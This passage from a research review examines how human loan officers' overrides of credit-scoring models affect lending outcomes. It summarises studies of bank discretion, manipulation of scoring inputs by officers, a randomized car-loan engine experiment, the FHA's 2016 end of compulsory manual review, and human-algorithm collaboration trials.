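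Small savings banks upgraded firms more often, and large ones downgraded them more often. Gropp and colleagues trace this to where firms choose to borrow. A firm with poor accounts but a good explanation has reason to go to a small bank that will consider it. A bank that relies on scores is left with more firms that are worse than their scores suggest, so it may downgrade firms across the board, which drives away more of the good ones. The small banks ended up with borrowers who looked riskier on paper but did not default more often. By the same logic, if a lender stopped allowing low-side overrides, its applicant pool might get worse, even if those overrides had been no better than chance.

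The measure treats everything outside the financial statements as soft information, even though some of it may be facts that someone else could check. It also can't distinguish one officer's hunch from the answers to a standard set of questions about the firm.

Two smaller studies agree with Gropp and colleagues. Degryse and co-authors examined detailed files from a single bank and found that only soft information explained the officers' use of discretion, and that it also influenced how much the bank lent. Gropp and colleagues cite that study as evidence that soft information makes a bank's screening more accurate. In *The Relevance of Soft Information for Predicting Small Business Credit Default*, Cornée collected the details of 389 loans by hand from a French social bank, which lends mainly to social enterprises. Soft information, especially about the quality of a firm's management, improved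 the prediction of default. It was worth the cost of collecting, and a comparison with earlier studies suggested that it is worth more when a borrower is harder to assess from its accounts. Because the sample is small and the borrowers are very unusual, the study is better evidence that soft information can help than of how much it helps.

### How far managers move a scorecard's rating

Larger firms have fuller accounts, so human judgment should add less. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers of a large US commercial bank, mostly on the West Coast, between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard rated each customer's risk from 1 (low) to 15 (high), and a manager then set the final rating. The managers were not the loan officers who brought in the business. The bank judged officers on the number of deals and managers on the amount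 of risk, so that neither had much reason to approve a bad loan.

The managers changed ratings often, mostly towards higher risk. Some changes were large, such as a move from 7 to 13. Most changes involved customers in the middle of the scale, and some managers departed from the scorecard much more than others. Managers also seem to have used less discretion as the decade went on. US mortgage lenders also override mostly towards caution, rejecting far more applicants the underwriting engine approved than they approve among those it rejected.

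Harding and Vasconcelos then trained several programs to predict the managers' final ratings from the information the bank held. The programs reproduced more than 95% of the managers' choices. They relied mainly on the firms' finances, even when the researchers withheld the scorecard's rating, and gave less weight to judgements about a firm's management.

So most of what the managers did followed a pattern that the bank could write into its software. A manager who reliably marks up firms with low cash reserves is applying a rule, even if nobody has written it down. The 95% figure slightly overstates how well the programs did, because a program that copied the scorecard would be right whenever the manager left the rating alone. The bank also rated the average customer more than eight times, so many of the cases are similar.

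The study does not show that the managers were right. The data contain only 359 defaults, and Harding and Vasconcelos chose not to study repayment, partly because commercial lenders so often renegotiate troubled loans before they default. They also could not see whether managers had altered a firm's balance sheet before the scorecard ran, for example by putting their own value on its property. The scorecard would then produce a different rating with no sign of an override.

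### Good at asking, poor at adding up

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tried to separate loan officers' skill with numbers from their skill at gathering information. The lender, a large Chinese firm that served small businesses, assigned borrowers to officers at random, and Liu could see all the hard information its officers saw. An officer read the borrower's accounts and personal details, could phone to learn more, and then decided on the loan.

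Liu built two kinds of model. The first used the hard information to predict whether a borrower would repay. In a test on loans not used in training, giving the larger loans to the borrowers this model rated safest would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. The second kind used the same information to predict an individual officer's decisions. Liu treated the part of those decisions that the model could not explain as the officer's soft information. This part could also include moods and mistakes, but it strongly predicted how the loans turned out, so it was not just noise.

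The officers were much weaker at using the figures. The repayment model had 147 useful variables, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers mostly weighed their variables one at a time. A simple additive formula accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in their modelled decisions but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions, which drew on more complicated patterns.

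Officers also overreacted to unusually bad figures in borrowers' accounts and lent these borrowers too little. Such a figure does predict default, but only weakly. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had one, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't. If one borrower in ten defaulted, a rate chosen for illustration, about 17 in 100 would have a bad figure, and 14 of those 17 would still repay.

The same figures also made officers more curious, however. When something in the accounts stood out, they gathered more soft information, for instance by asking why the firm's cash flow had jumped. Liu trained a program on the loans of the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and it got better results than either people or software alone. The program learned to favour recorded facts that tend to accompany useful unrecorded ones.

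Liu's officers were mostly choosing how much to lend rather than overriding approvals or denials, but the findings help to explain how the same lender could have both well-founded and badly founded overrides. An officer who departs from the engine because of a phone call may be adding useful information, while one who reacts to an alarming number in the file is probably doing worse than the engine would.

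### Busy officers and officers on commission

The value of an officer's judgement also depends on working conditions. Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, studied a large US federal credit union whose officers have considerable authority over loans. Their lending based on soft information turned out worse when they were busy and just before weekends and holidays.

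How loan officers are paid also affects repayment. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, analysed an experiment in which a bank began paying some small-business loan officers according to how much they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, their loans were 15% larger, and they gave more weight to hard information. The loans they approved looked the same on paper as before but defaulted 24% more often.

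Since the recorded facts had not changed, the loss must have come from something outside the records. The title gives the economists' explanation. Officers chasing volume have less reason to find out or act on things that would stop a loan. Another possibility is that some of the recorded facts were no longer true.

### Changing the figures until the system approves

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank based its decisions on hard information alone. Its system gave each applicant an internal rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than the cutoff. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's data and request a new rating as many times as they liked.

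The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One risk-management system stored them all, but the officers generally didn't know about it and the bank had rarely used it. It held 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

Officers had good reason to try again. They could earn a bonus of up to 25% on top of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting an application accepted was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving an accepted applicant's rating by one grade. Managers also ranked officers against one another every week. Nobody checked individual applications before the bank paid out the money, although the risk department later inspected a random sample.

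On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, moved the cutoff from 14 to 11, so applicants rated 12, 13 or 14 no longer qualified. It did not change the officers' sales targets. If officers re-entered applications only to correct honest mistakes, the new cutoff should not have changed how often they did so, since typing errors are no more common just below a cutoff than just above it.

Loan officers made more scoring attempts when an application first fell on the failing side of the cutoff. Before the cutoff changed, applications that first scored 14 (a pass) averaged 2.09 attempts, and those that first scored 15 (a fail) averaged 3.23. After the change, the jump came between 11 and 12, with averages of 1.93 and 2.76. Officers also made more attempts on larger loans, which paid them more, and when they had closed few loans in the previous three months. They made fewer for existing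 customers, whose ratings depended more on the bank's own account records, which officers could not edit.

Berg and colleagues describe a loan officer who entered an application for €4,000 in May 2009, listing the customer's income as €1,900 a month and existing debts as €23,000. The application was rated 12, one grade short of the cutoff. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which changed the rating to 11. Apparently having second thoughts, the officer then raised the debts to €19,000, and the rating fell below the cutoff again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

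Repayment records matter because not every case is so clear. The table gives the share of loans that defaulted within a year.

| Loans | One or two attempts | Three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All, while the cutoff was 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Rated exactly 14 in that period | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All, after the cutoff moved to 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated exactly 11 in that period | 7.83% | 10.11% |

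Loans with many attempts defaulted more often than loans with few, but the difference was significant only at the cutoff. Two grades to the safe side of it, the two groups defaulted about equally often. If the cause were that people with messy finances are harder to enter correctly and are also worse risks, the difference should appear at every rating. Defaults were also more common when the attempts followed one another quickly, and when the officer had reduced the applicant's debts or costs. An officer needs a document to add income but can reduce debts by leaving one out.

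The first rating also turned out to be the more reliable one. If officers were adding real information in later attempts, the change between the first and last ratings should have helped to predict default, but Berg and colleagues found that it did not.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl estimate in the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020) that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread among officers, and weak performers did more of it towards the end of the year.

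This evidence fits with the better record of the savings banks. Savings bank officers could openly depart from the scoring and earned very little commission, and the borrowers they chose repaid as well as others. Officers at Berg and colleagues' bank had no authority to depart from the scoring and earned a good deal from loan volume, and they let in borrowers who repaid worse. The two banking systems differ in many ways, so this contrast alone can't show why repayment differed. But the pay experiment, which changed incentives within a single bank, also produced worse loans, so pay is a more likely cause than discretion.

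### An override rate of zero

The bank's official records would show an override rate of zero, because every loan it made had passed the system and every application that finally failed stayed rejected.

Suppose 200 applications to a bank like this fail at the first attempt (the numbers are invented). Officers change the data and get 70 of them through. In 30 of those cases they fixed a real mistake, and in the other 40 they made the applicant look better than the truth. The official record shows 130 rejections and no overrides. An auditor who compared first verdicts with final decisions would count 70 low-side overrides out of 200, or 35%, which is too high because it includes the honest corrections. With accurate data, 170 applicants would have failed, and officers got 40 of them approved, so the real rate is about 24%.

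Banning overrides can therefore lower the recorded override rate while making the loans worse. When an officer openly overrides a rejection, the officer must record a name and a reason, and the bank can track how the loan performs. The bank can't track loans approved because an officer understated a customer's debts by €9,000, since their files look like any others.

Requiring a second person's approval helps, but loan officers adapt to that as well. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that small-business loan officers inflate the ratings they propose when a credit officer has to approve them. The credit officers expect this and reverse part of the inflation. They may then look harsh in the records because they often lower clients' ratings, even though they are mostly undoing a colleague's inflation.

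Altered figures can also make later scoring models less accurate. A bank that rebuilds its model from its official records will use the last version of each application, so the customer with at least €19,000 of debts will be entered as having €10,000. If enough customers like that default, the new model will underestimate how much low debts reduce the risk of default, and it will give people whose debts really are low worse scores than they should get.

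## Taking the human out: a car-loan experiment and an FHA rule change

Bank records show how loans turned out when employees had a say in them, but not how the same bank would have done without the employees. Two studies come closer to that comparison. In one, a US car lender randomly assigned half of its applications to software and half to its staff. The other examines the FHA's 2016 decision to end a rule that required lenders to have a person review a group of high-risk mortgage applicants even if its scorecard would otherwise have accepted them.

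### Two million applications, split at random

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large lender that buys car loans from dealers. After a customer chooses a car, the dealer sends the credit application to several lenders at once. Each interested lender offers an interest rate and a discount from face value at which it will buy the loan. The dealer takes the most profitable bid that the customer will accept. The lender in the study usually competes with three to ten others for each loan. Its customers have poor credit and pay about 19% interest, and nearly a quarter of them default.

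Until the end of 2012, human underwriters decided every application and set the price. The lender then introduced an engine that could do both, and gave each new application a 50% chance of going to it. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans, split almost evenly between the engine and the underwriters. Late in the period, managers had come to trust the engine and sent it more than half of the applications. The economists compare loans made in the same month, which should limit any resulting distortion.

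The engine was simple. Jansen and colleagues explain in an online appendix that it put facts such as credit score and income into an equation whose weights came from a regression. The underwriters used similar facts but followed a guideline that sorts borrowers into risk tiers and sets one interest rate for each tier.

### Estimating profit on unfinished loans

The economists measured profit as everything the lender collected on a loan, in present value, minus what it paid for the loan, divided by what it paid. Their data end in July 2019, when only about 19,000 of the loans had been due to finish. For loans still running, they estimated the profit:

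expected profit = Σ q(d) × [payments before month d + recovery after a default in month d] + (1 − Σ q(d)) × all payments − price paid

Here q(d) is the chance that the borrower defaults in month d. To estimate it, they trained three kinds of model on more than 15 years of the lender's older loans and combined the results.

Suppose the lender pays $10,000 for a loan (the numbers are invented). The borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting after a year, which leaves the lender with $7,700 from payments and the sale of the car, and a 15% chance of defaulting after two years, which leaves $9,200. The borrower has a 75% chance of paying in full, which brings in $14,000. The lender can expect 770 + 1,380 + 10,500 = $12,650, a profit of 26.5%.

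The model uses only the recorded facts, so if an underwriter learned something useful from the dealer, the profit estimate won't reflect it until the borrower pays or defaults. Loans that had run their full term need no estimate, and on those the engine's lead was 2.5 percentage points, against 2.7 on all loans, so the estimates do not seem to be producing the result.

### What the engine gained

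The staff's loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the engine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The headline figure of "10.2% higher profit" is relative (2.7 ÷ 26.4), as is the "6.8% lower default", which is a fall of 1.6 points from 23.5%. The engine's loans defaulted less even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, which makes a loan harder to repay.

Jansen and colleagues reported in a 2021 presentation that adjusting for the borrower, the car and the dealer leaves a profit gap of 2.4 points and widens the default gap to 2.1, so if anything, the engine's loans looked slightly riskier on paper. The underwriters' interest rates also differed a little more from what the recorded facts would predict. The underwriters may have been using soft information, but if so, it did not improve their results overall.

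Random assignment made the two groups of applications alike, but not the two groups of loans, because only about 7% of applications became loans. If the engine offers a customer a 20% rate and a rival lender offers 19%, the customer will probably borrow from the rival, and the first lender never learns how that customer would have repaid. The experiment therefore compares two ways of running a loan portfolio, and part of the engine's advantage may come from which customers accepted its offers.

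Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, raised a related problem. The economists had no data on rejected applicants, so they could not check that the two groups were alike, and she wanted to know more about how the lender had made the assignments. Nothing suggests that the assignment failed, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

### Where the underwriters fell behind

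Jansen and colleagues write in their published summary that the engine and the staff performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Their appendix suggests a weaker conclusion. It splits borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio, and gives the engine's profit lead in percentage points for each combination.

| | High debts | Medium debts | Low debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
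| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The engine was ahead at every level of borrower risk. It led by 2.6 points among the safest borrowers, which is about its average lead, and by twice that among the riskiest.

The economists then tried to separate risk from complexity, which they define as how large a default model's error is likely to be on a given loan. If a borrower has a 20% chance of default and the model gets that right, its average error is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For a borrower with a 40% chance, it is 0.48. Complexity therefore depends partly on risk, but also on other factors. In the lender's older records, errors were larger for loans on older cars and smaller for borrowers who had once been bankrupt. With both measures in the same regression, the engine's lead grew with complexity but did not reliably grow with the risk of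 default. The underwriters seem to have had trouble with borrowers who were hard to predict, including some for whom a dealer might make a case.

Incentives were the other problem. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. To make one, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made it harder to outbid other lenders. The underwriters' loans clustered right at 125%, and the borrowers there had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies.

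The engine's lead in profit was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points on nearby loans. The gap in defaults within three years was also 8 points wider just below the limit. The staff seem to have kept to the letter of the rule by choosing what to bid on and how cheaply. The economists looked for inflated car values, which would have brought loans under the limit dishonestly, and found no sign of them.

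Indarte reports that the lender paid its underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly sum that depended on how their loans performed. The per-contract payment rewards underwriters for winning the auction, which they can do by charging too little. She adds that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the algorithm's lead on those loans could also be an effect of pay. She suggests checking whether the pile-up at 125% was larger among complex loans. Without a test like this, it is unclear how much of the 2.7 points came from poor arithmetic and how much from commission.

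### An underwriter who never saw the verdict

The underwriters in this experiment worked in place of the engine and did not see its verdict, so they could not override it. The 2.7 points measure what the lender gained by replacing them with the engine.

The experiment does not show whether the same people would do better or worse than the engine if they could see its verdict and override it, because people who are worse on average can still be right when they disagree. Suppose they know something useful about one application in 20, and overriding the engine there raises profit by 6 points. A lender that allowed only those overrides would earn 0.3 points more than with the engine alone. If they also overrode one application in ten on a hunch and lost 5 points each time, the lender would earn 0.2 points less than with the engine alone.

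Two of the findings bear on overrides. Review bands and "refer" verdicts send doubtful cases to people, and this lender's staff did worst relative to the engine on the cases that were hardest to predict. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers of referred cases usually have more documents and more time than an underwriter bidding against rivals. The result still weakens the assumption that human review helps with difficult cases.

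The other is the clustering at 125%. A lender that requires an exception above some limit should expect its staff to make many loans at or just below it. The same applies to limits on overrides.

### A rule that sent applicants to a person

HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required lenders to underwrite FHA loans by hand when the borrower had a credit score below 620 and debts above 43% of income. The rule applied to loans whose case numbers the FHA assigned on or after 1 April 2013. HUD expected TOTAL, the FHA's scorecard, to return "Refer" for these loans by that date, and told lenders to downgrade any "Accept" themselves. The underwriter had to document the strengths that justified exceeding the usual debt limits, and sign under a personal identifier instead of the engine's.

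The FHA removed the rule in August 2016. It reinstated part of the rule for case numbers assigned from 18 March 2019, according to FHA (2019), a notice to lenders.

The change removed one compulsory step, but underwriters still had to review the applicants whom TOTAL referred. It also changed the override count, because an approval that overrode a "Refer" in July 2016 would have matched an "Accept" in September.

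### Building the comparison

Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, used the removal of compulsory review to measure its effects. They studied FHA home purchase loans from the year before and the year after August 2016, using Ginnie Mae's records, which cover about 97% of FHA loans. Starting earlier would have added little, because lenders made very few loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620 until August 2015, when the FHA changed how it judged lenders' default records.

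The comparison group is borrowers with scores above 620, whom the rule never covered. The economists first counted loans at each debt-to-income ratio. To make the two groups comparable, they divided each count by the number of loans in the same group with ratios of 35% or less, where the rule had no visible effect. Then they assumed that, without the change, the low-score pattern would have shifted by as much as the high-score pattern did:

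expected share (low scores, after) = share (low scores, before) + [share (high scores, after) − share (high scores, before)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the change lenders made 40 low-score loans at a ratio of 46% for every 1,000 at 35% or below, a share of 0.04. After the change, the same share among high-score borrowers rises from 0.20 to 0.22, so the expected low-score share also rises by 0.02, to 0.06. If lenders then make 1,100 low-score loans at 35% or below, the expected number at 46% is 66. If they actually make 150, the economists attribute the other 84 to the rule change. They add up these differences for every ratio above 35%. When they repeated the calculation as if the change had happened in August 2015, they found almost no difference, so a general loosening of standards is an unlikely explanation.

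### More lending, at about the same default rate

After the FHA rule change, lending to borrowers with credit scores below 620 rose by 10.3%. Before the change, 8% to 9% of loans to this group went to borrowers whose debts exceeded 43% of their income. That share rose to 23% two months after the change and to nearly 37% after five months. There was no sudden change among high-score borrowers.

Some of the growth in loans with ratios above 43% came from people who would have borrowed anyway. For every 1,000 low-score loans that the economists expected without the change, there were about 189 more with ratios above 43% and about 86 fewer between 35% and 43%, which gives the net increase of 103. Presumably many of the 86 borrowers would otherwise have chosen smaller loans to stay under 43%.

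Both before and after the rule change, about 14% of low-score borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above 43% fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Gao and colleagues found no significant rise in that rate relative to other borrowers, and most of their estimates showed a slight decrease. The result held over three, four and five years, for shorter payment delays, and in the counties where unemployment grew most.

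The default rate did not rise when borrowers were let in without a review, which suggests that the reviews had been keeping out people about as reliable as those they let through. If reviewers had been picking out the good risks, the newcomers should have defaulted more often and pushed the rate up. The average could hide a modest difference, though, because the extra high-debt loans included both newcomers and borrowers who had moved across the line. Suppose the 86 who moved across the line fell behind 12% of the time, like low-score borrowers in general, and the 103 newcomers did so 16% of the time. The rate for all 189 would be 14.2%, and the newcomers' weaker record would be almost invisible.

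The FHA's overall risk did rise, because it was insuring more loans to risky borrowers. Gao and colleagues calculate that the change increased FHA loan volume by 1.1% and raised the average serious delinquency rate by a relative 1.6%, from roughly 6% to 6.1%. To cover this, the FHA would have had to charge all its borrowers another 0.018 percentage points a year, about $36 on a $200,000 loan.

The FHA was more alarmed, and said in its notice that dropping the rule had contributed to a "significant increase in higher-risk loans". By late 2018 more than 13% of its new loans went to borrowers with credit scores below 620, a share nearly a fifth higher than in the previous fiscal year. That does not contradict the economists' result, since the FHA was counting risky loans, while the economists examined whether loans of a given kind had become worse. But the notice contains no evidence that manual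 review would pick the better borrowers from that group.

The FHA's partial return to manual review in 2019 does little to show whether the result holds in reverse. The FHA did not publish which combinations of credit score and debt would trigger a review (RealTrends, 2019), and Gao and colleagues found that the change barely affected the number of loans to borrowers with scores below 620 and debt-to-income ratios above 43%.

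### Bad judgement, or no judgement

Compulsory review can reduce lending because reviewers reject applicants or because lenders don't want to do the reviews. Many smaller lenders refuse to underwrite by hand because the resulting loans are harder to sell, according to Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders*. These lenders turned away applicants who needed manual review without anyone judging their files.

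Gao and colleagues found that the same lenders refused affected applicants less often after the change, although the economists had to approximate credit scores and debt ratios, which the public records of the time lacked. Lenders that had made at least one such loan before the change made 81% of them afterwards. That argues against new entrants as the main cause, but one loan is a low threshold, and a lender that had made one reluctantly before starting in earnest would count as existing. Lending grew by about 12% where lenders were less busy and by 5% where they were busier, which doesn't fit relief from overwork as the explanation.

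Fear of liability fits the evidence better. If an FHA borrower defaults and the FHA finds a mistake in the underwriting, it can hold the lender responsible, and an approval by the FHA's own scorecard is easier to defend than an underwriter's opinion. Banks, which the economists expected to worry more about regulators than other lenders, increased this lending by 16%, compared with 11% at non-banks. The economists think it mattered both that lenders feared liability and that the recorded facts were sufficient, but they can't measure how much each contributed.

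After the rule change, lending rose by about 11% for White and Hispanic borrowers with low scores and by 1.4% for Black borrowers, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It rose by 13.6% for borrowers with above-average incomes for their area and by 3.8% for the rest. If prejudiced reviewers had been the main barrier for Black applicants, removing the compulsory review should have helped them more. The economists' model of borrowers' choices attributes about a third of the gap between Black borrowers and the others to smaller gains in approval and the rest to weaker demand, perhaps because people lacked a down payment or had not heard of the change. That split depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

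### One firm at random, or a whole market at once

Random assignment keeps other changes between 2013 and 2019 from biasing the car-loan study, because a recession or a new law would have affected both groups of applications. However, the study covers a single lender, with one guideline and one pay scheme. Indarte doubted that the result would carry over to small-business loans, where soft information matters more.

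The FHA study covers nearly every lender in its market and includes their responses to the rule, which could not be observed in an experiment inside one firm. But it relies on the assumption that borrowers above and below 620 would have followed the same trend without the rule change. Wallace (2024), discussing *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* at a conference, called the measurement credible but thought it hard to separate the effect of the 2016 change from those of the scorecard's 2012 revision and other new rules on borrowers' debts. The revision is less of a concern because the FHA used the same version of TOTAL throughout the two years. The other policies could matter if they affected borrowers below 620 differently.

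The car lender's engine made about as many loans as the staff did, but at higher rates and with fewer defaults. The FHA's change led to more loans, with almost no difference in interest rates or in defaults among similar borrowers. Incentives are one likely reason for the different results. The car underwriters earned money on every contract and lent at rates that were too low. Mortgage underwriters had to sign off on loans that could later cost their employers a great deal, so they had reason to lend too little. If that is right, a car lender that paid its underwriters a flat salary might gain a good deal less than 2.7 points by replacing them with the same engine.

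## Experiments in which people kept the final say

The car lender's underwriters never saw the engine's verdict, so Jansen and colleagues could show that the engine outperformed the underwriters but not how they would have done with its help. In most lending, a person sees the software's output and then decides. Researchers have tested that arrangement at microlenders in Asia, among suppliers that sell on credit, at a small-business bank in Colombia, and with loan staff judging old applications. Most of these experiments found some average gain, usually from a small share of the cases, and people were not always good at identifying those cases.

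### How often an override has to be right

On a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects a mistake or makes one. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 applications and gets 80 wrong. One team of reviewers overrides it 40 times and is right 30 times, so the number of mistakes falls to 80 − 30 + 10 = 60. A second team overrides it 200 times and is right 60 times. The second team corrects twice as many mistakes as the first, but the total rises to 80 − 60 + 140 = 160, double the number the algorithm made by itself.

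At least half of a lender's overrides would have to be right for it to break even if all mistakes cost the same, but a bad loan costs more than a good one earns. The bank in the earlier example needed 12 good personal loans to make up for one bad one. When its staff decline applicants whom the engine approved (high-side overrides), the bank comes out ahead if more than one in 13 of those applicants would have defaulted. When staff approve applicants whom the engine declined (low-side overrides), at least 12 in 13 have to repay for the bank to break even. Staff can therefore be wrong about most of the people they decline and still make money for the bank, though they turn away many sound applicants in the process.

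An experiment that counts only correct decisions gives a lost customer the same weight as a defaulted loan, even though their costs differ.

### When the algorithm's reasons contradict each other

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment at a Chinese microlender in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and saw the algorithm's recommendation either with or without its main reasons. In all four combinations, evaluator and algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone, although the size of the gain varied.

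Lu, one of the three, said in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview about the study, that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. Lu said the gain came from a relatively small set of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and the evaluator corrected it.

Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not raise the rate of disagreement much, but it made their overrides more often correct. Evaluators did best when the reasons did not fit together, which the researchers call self-contradiction. In these cases they were more likely to disagree, and their disagreement was more likely to be right. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends refusing an applicant and lists three main factors: a steady income, a small loan relative to that income, and a new phone number. The first two normally count in an applicant's favour, so the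 list gives the evaluator a reason to recheck this particular file that the recommendation alone would not.

Some evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often simply because they judged applicants differently, and this did not improve the results. Past a certain point, more disagreement made decisions worse, as it did for the second team of reviewers above.

According to Lu, the overrides also reduced wrongful rejections of good applicants without a significant rise in approvals that ended in default. These were low-side overrides, which approve applicants the model would reject. They require more accurate selection than high-side overrides, so the evaluators seem to have chosen with some care.

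The researchers controlled what evaluators saw, but the evaluators chose how often to disagree. The harm linked to frequent disagreement could therefore partly reflect the kind of evaluator who disagrees often, and a lender that capped disagreement might not get the same benefit. The finding about contradictory reasons is easier to apply, because software could flag files with such reasons for a second look.

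### More facts about the borrower, with and without reasons

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), an experiment by two of the same researchers at a large Asian microlender, found that people helped only under narrower conditions. The experiment varied how much evaluators knew about each applicant, whether they worked with a machine-learning model, and whether the model's output came with explanations.

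*Better together*, an article in W. P. Carey News, published by Lu's business school, describes the two sets of information. The smaller set had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history at other microlenders. The larger set added about 60 more, many of which loan officers rarely see. The additions included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, online shopping, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant went to places such as cinemas, malls and hospitals.

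| Who decided | Share of loans that defaulted |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced the model | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, about 70 items | 10.6% |
| Model alone, about 70 items | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the model and its explanations, about 70 items | 3.1% |

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators who had the model and its explanations had a default rate 7.5 points lower than evaluators who worked alone with the same facts. The model by itself could account for 5.4 of those points, and the people added the other 2.1. Evaluators improved on the model only when they had both the large set of facts and the explanations. Those who had the explanations but only 12 facts still had a default rate about 2.5 points lower than evaluators working without the model, but the model could achieve that reduction by itself.

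Default rates can mislead here, because a lender can lower its rate just by refusing more people. Suppose a model approves 1,000 loans, of which 52 would default. If evaluators replace 21 of the borrowers who would default with 21 who would repay, 31 of the 1,000 loans default, or 3.1%. If they instead refuse 200 of the 1,000, including 27 who would default, 25 of the remaining 800 default, which is also 3.1%, but they have turned away 173 people who would have repaid. The 2.1-point drop would be worth more to borrowers if it came from the first kind of override.

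Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to what they call active rethinking. When the model treated an unfamiliar fact as important, evaluators connected it with other facts they had overlooked, some of which pointed to a mistake by the model. People were most useful on applicants whose features did not form a consistent pattern, while the model could handle the borderline cases.

That is awkward for lenders with review bands, and it seems to conflict with the car-loan experiment, in which staff did worst relative to the engine on the loans that were hardest to predict. But the car-loan underwriters judged those loans from scratch, while the microlender's evaluators had a recommendation and a list of reasons to challenge. Finding a flaw in an existing assessment may be easier than producing a new one.

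Evaluators who had the full information and the explanations also tended to correct the model's bias towards men, which reduced the gender gap. The model favoured men because it relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, and men play more online games than women.

They may have had more than one reason for doing so. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, studied repeat applications at a microlending platform and found that its human evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of beliefs about which applicants would repay. If the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's experiment had a similar leaning, two opposite biases could have partly cancelled out. The fall in defaults suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because approving women regardless of risk should have led to more bad loans. But that fall is an average over all the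 decisions, so some of them could still have involved favouritism.

### A slider for the credit line

A supplier that delivers goods and waits for payment is lending to its customer, and many suppliers buy credit scores to help decide how much to lend. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment run with Credit2B, a platform that serves such suppliers. The platform's neural network, introduced in 2017, predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit line. On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider that moved the recommended line up or down, and instructed them to use it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew it was in an experiment.

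The suppliers could already depart from the recommendation, within limits set by their employers' rules. Before the slider was introduced, the amount lent differed from the recommended line by an average of 51% in both groups. The gap then widened by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. Costello and colleagues call this an 18% larger increase, though 18 points is more than a third of the starting gap.

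Total lending did not change. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved money from the customers the model rated safest towards customers with lower scores. They departed furthest from the model for customers who bought from several competing suppliers and for private firms with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The model presumably had little information about those private firms.

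Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more in the slider group's portfolios than in the control group's, and fewer of its loans went to collection agencies. Its customers' scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose model does not use the platform's lending data, also rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. Suppliers with the slider did better only with private firms that had no social media accounts, not with listed companies or other private firms.

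Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider group did worse on all three measures. Experian scores, for instance, fell by 1.2 points more than in the control group. Orders to suppliers with the slider also grew 68% more, so these suppliers may have knowingly accepted some bad debts in return for sales. The model had been trained only to predict late payment, while suppliers also care about sales. But the order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so the economists could not tell whether the extra orders came from customers given extra credit. The figures also rest partly on customers' own projections, and 68% is a large difference for two months.

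The economists did not register in advance which kinds of customer they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also ran a computer search for the groups the slider affected most, and it found similar customers, which were private, had little or no social media and had at least four suppliers. This is reassuring about where people departed from the model, but the search did not test whether the departures led to better decisions.

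The results may not carry over to mortgages or personal loans. A supplier deals with the same customer month after month and sees its orders, so it learns things that a mortgage underwriter will never know about a family. Trade credit of this kind carries no interest, so only the amount can change. The model is also old, and a better one might leave people less to add. More recent evidence comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024.

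The platform also did not save slider adjustments, so the economists had to infer them from how much each supplier lent. Many suppliers had to file the platform's credit report to get a loan approved, and moving the slider changed the credit line in that report. A supplier's files could therefore show a loan that matched the credit report exactly, with no record of the override.

### Committees that knew a score was coming

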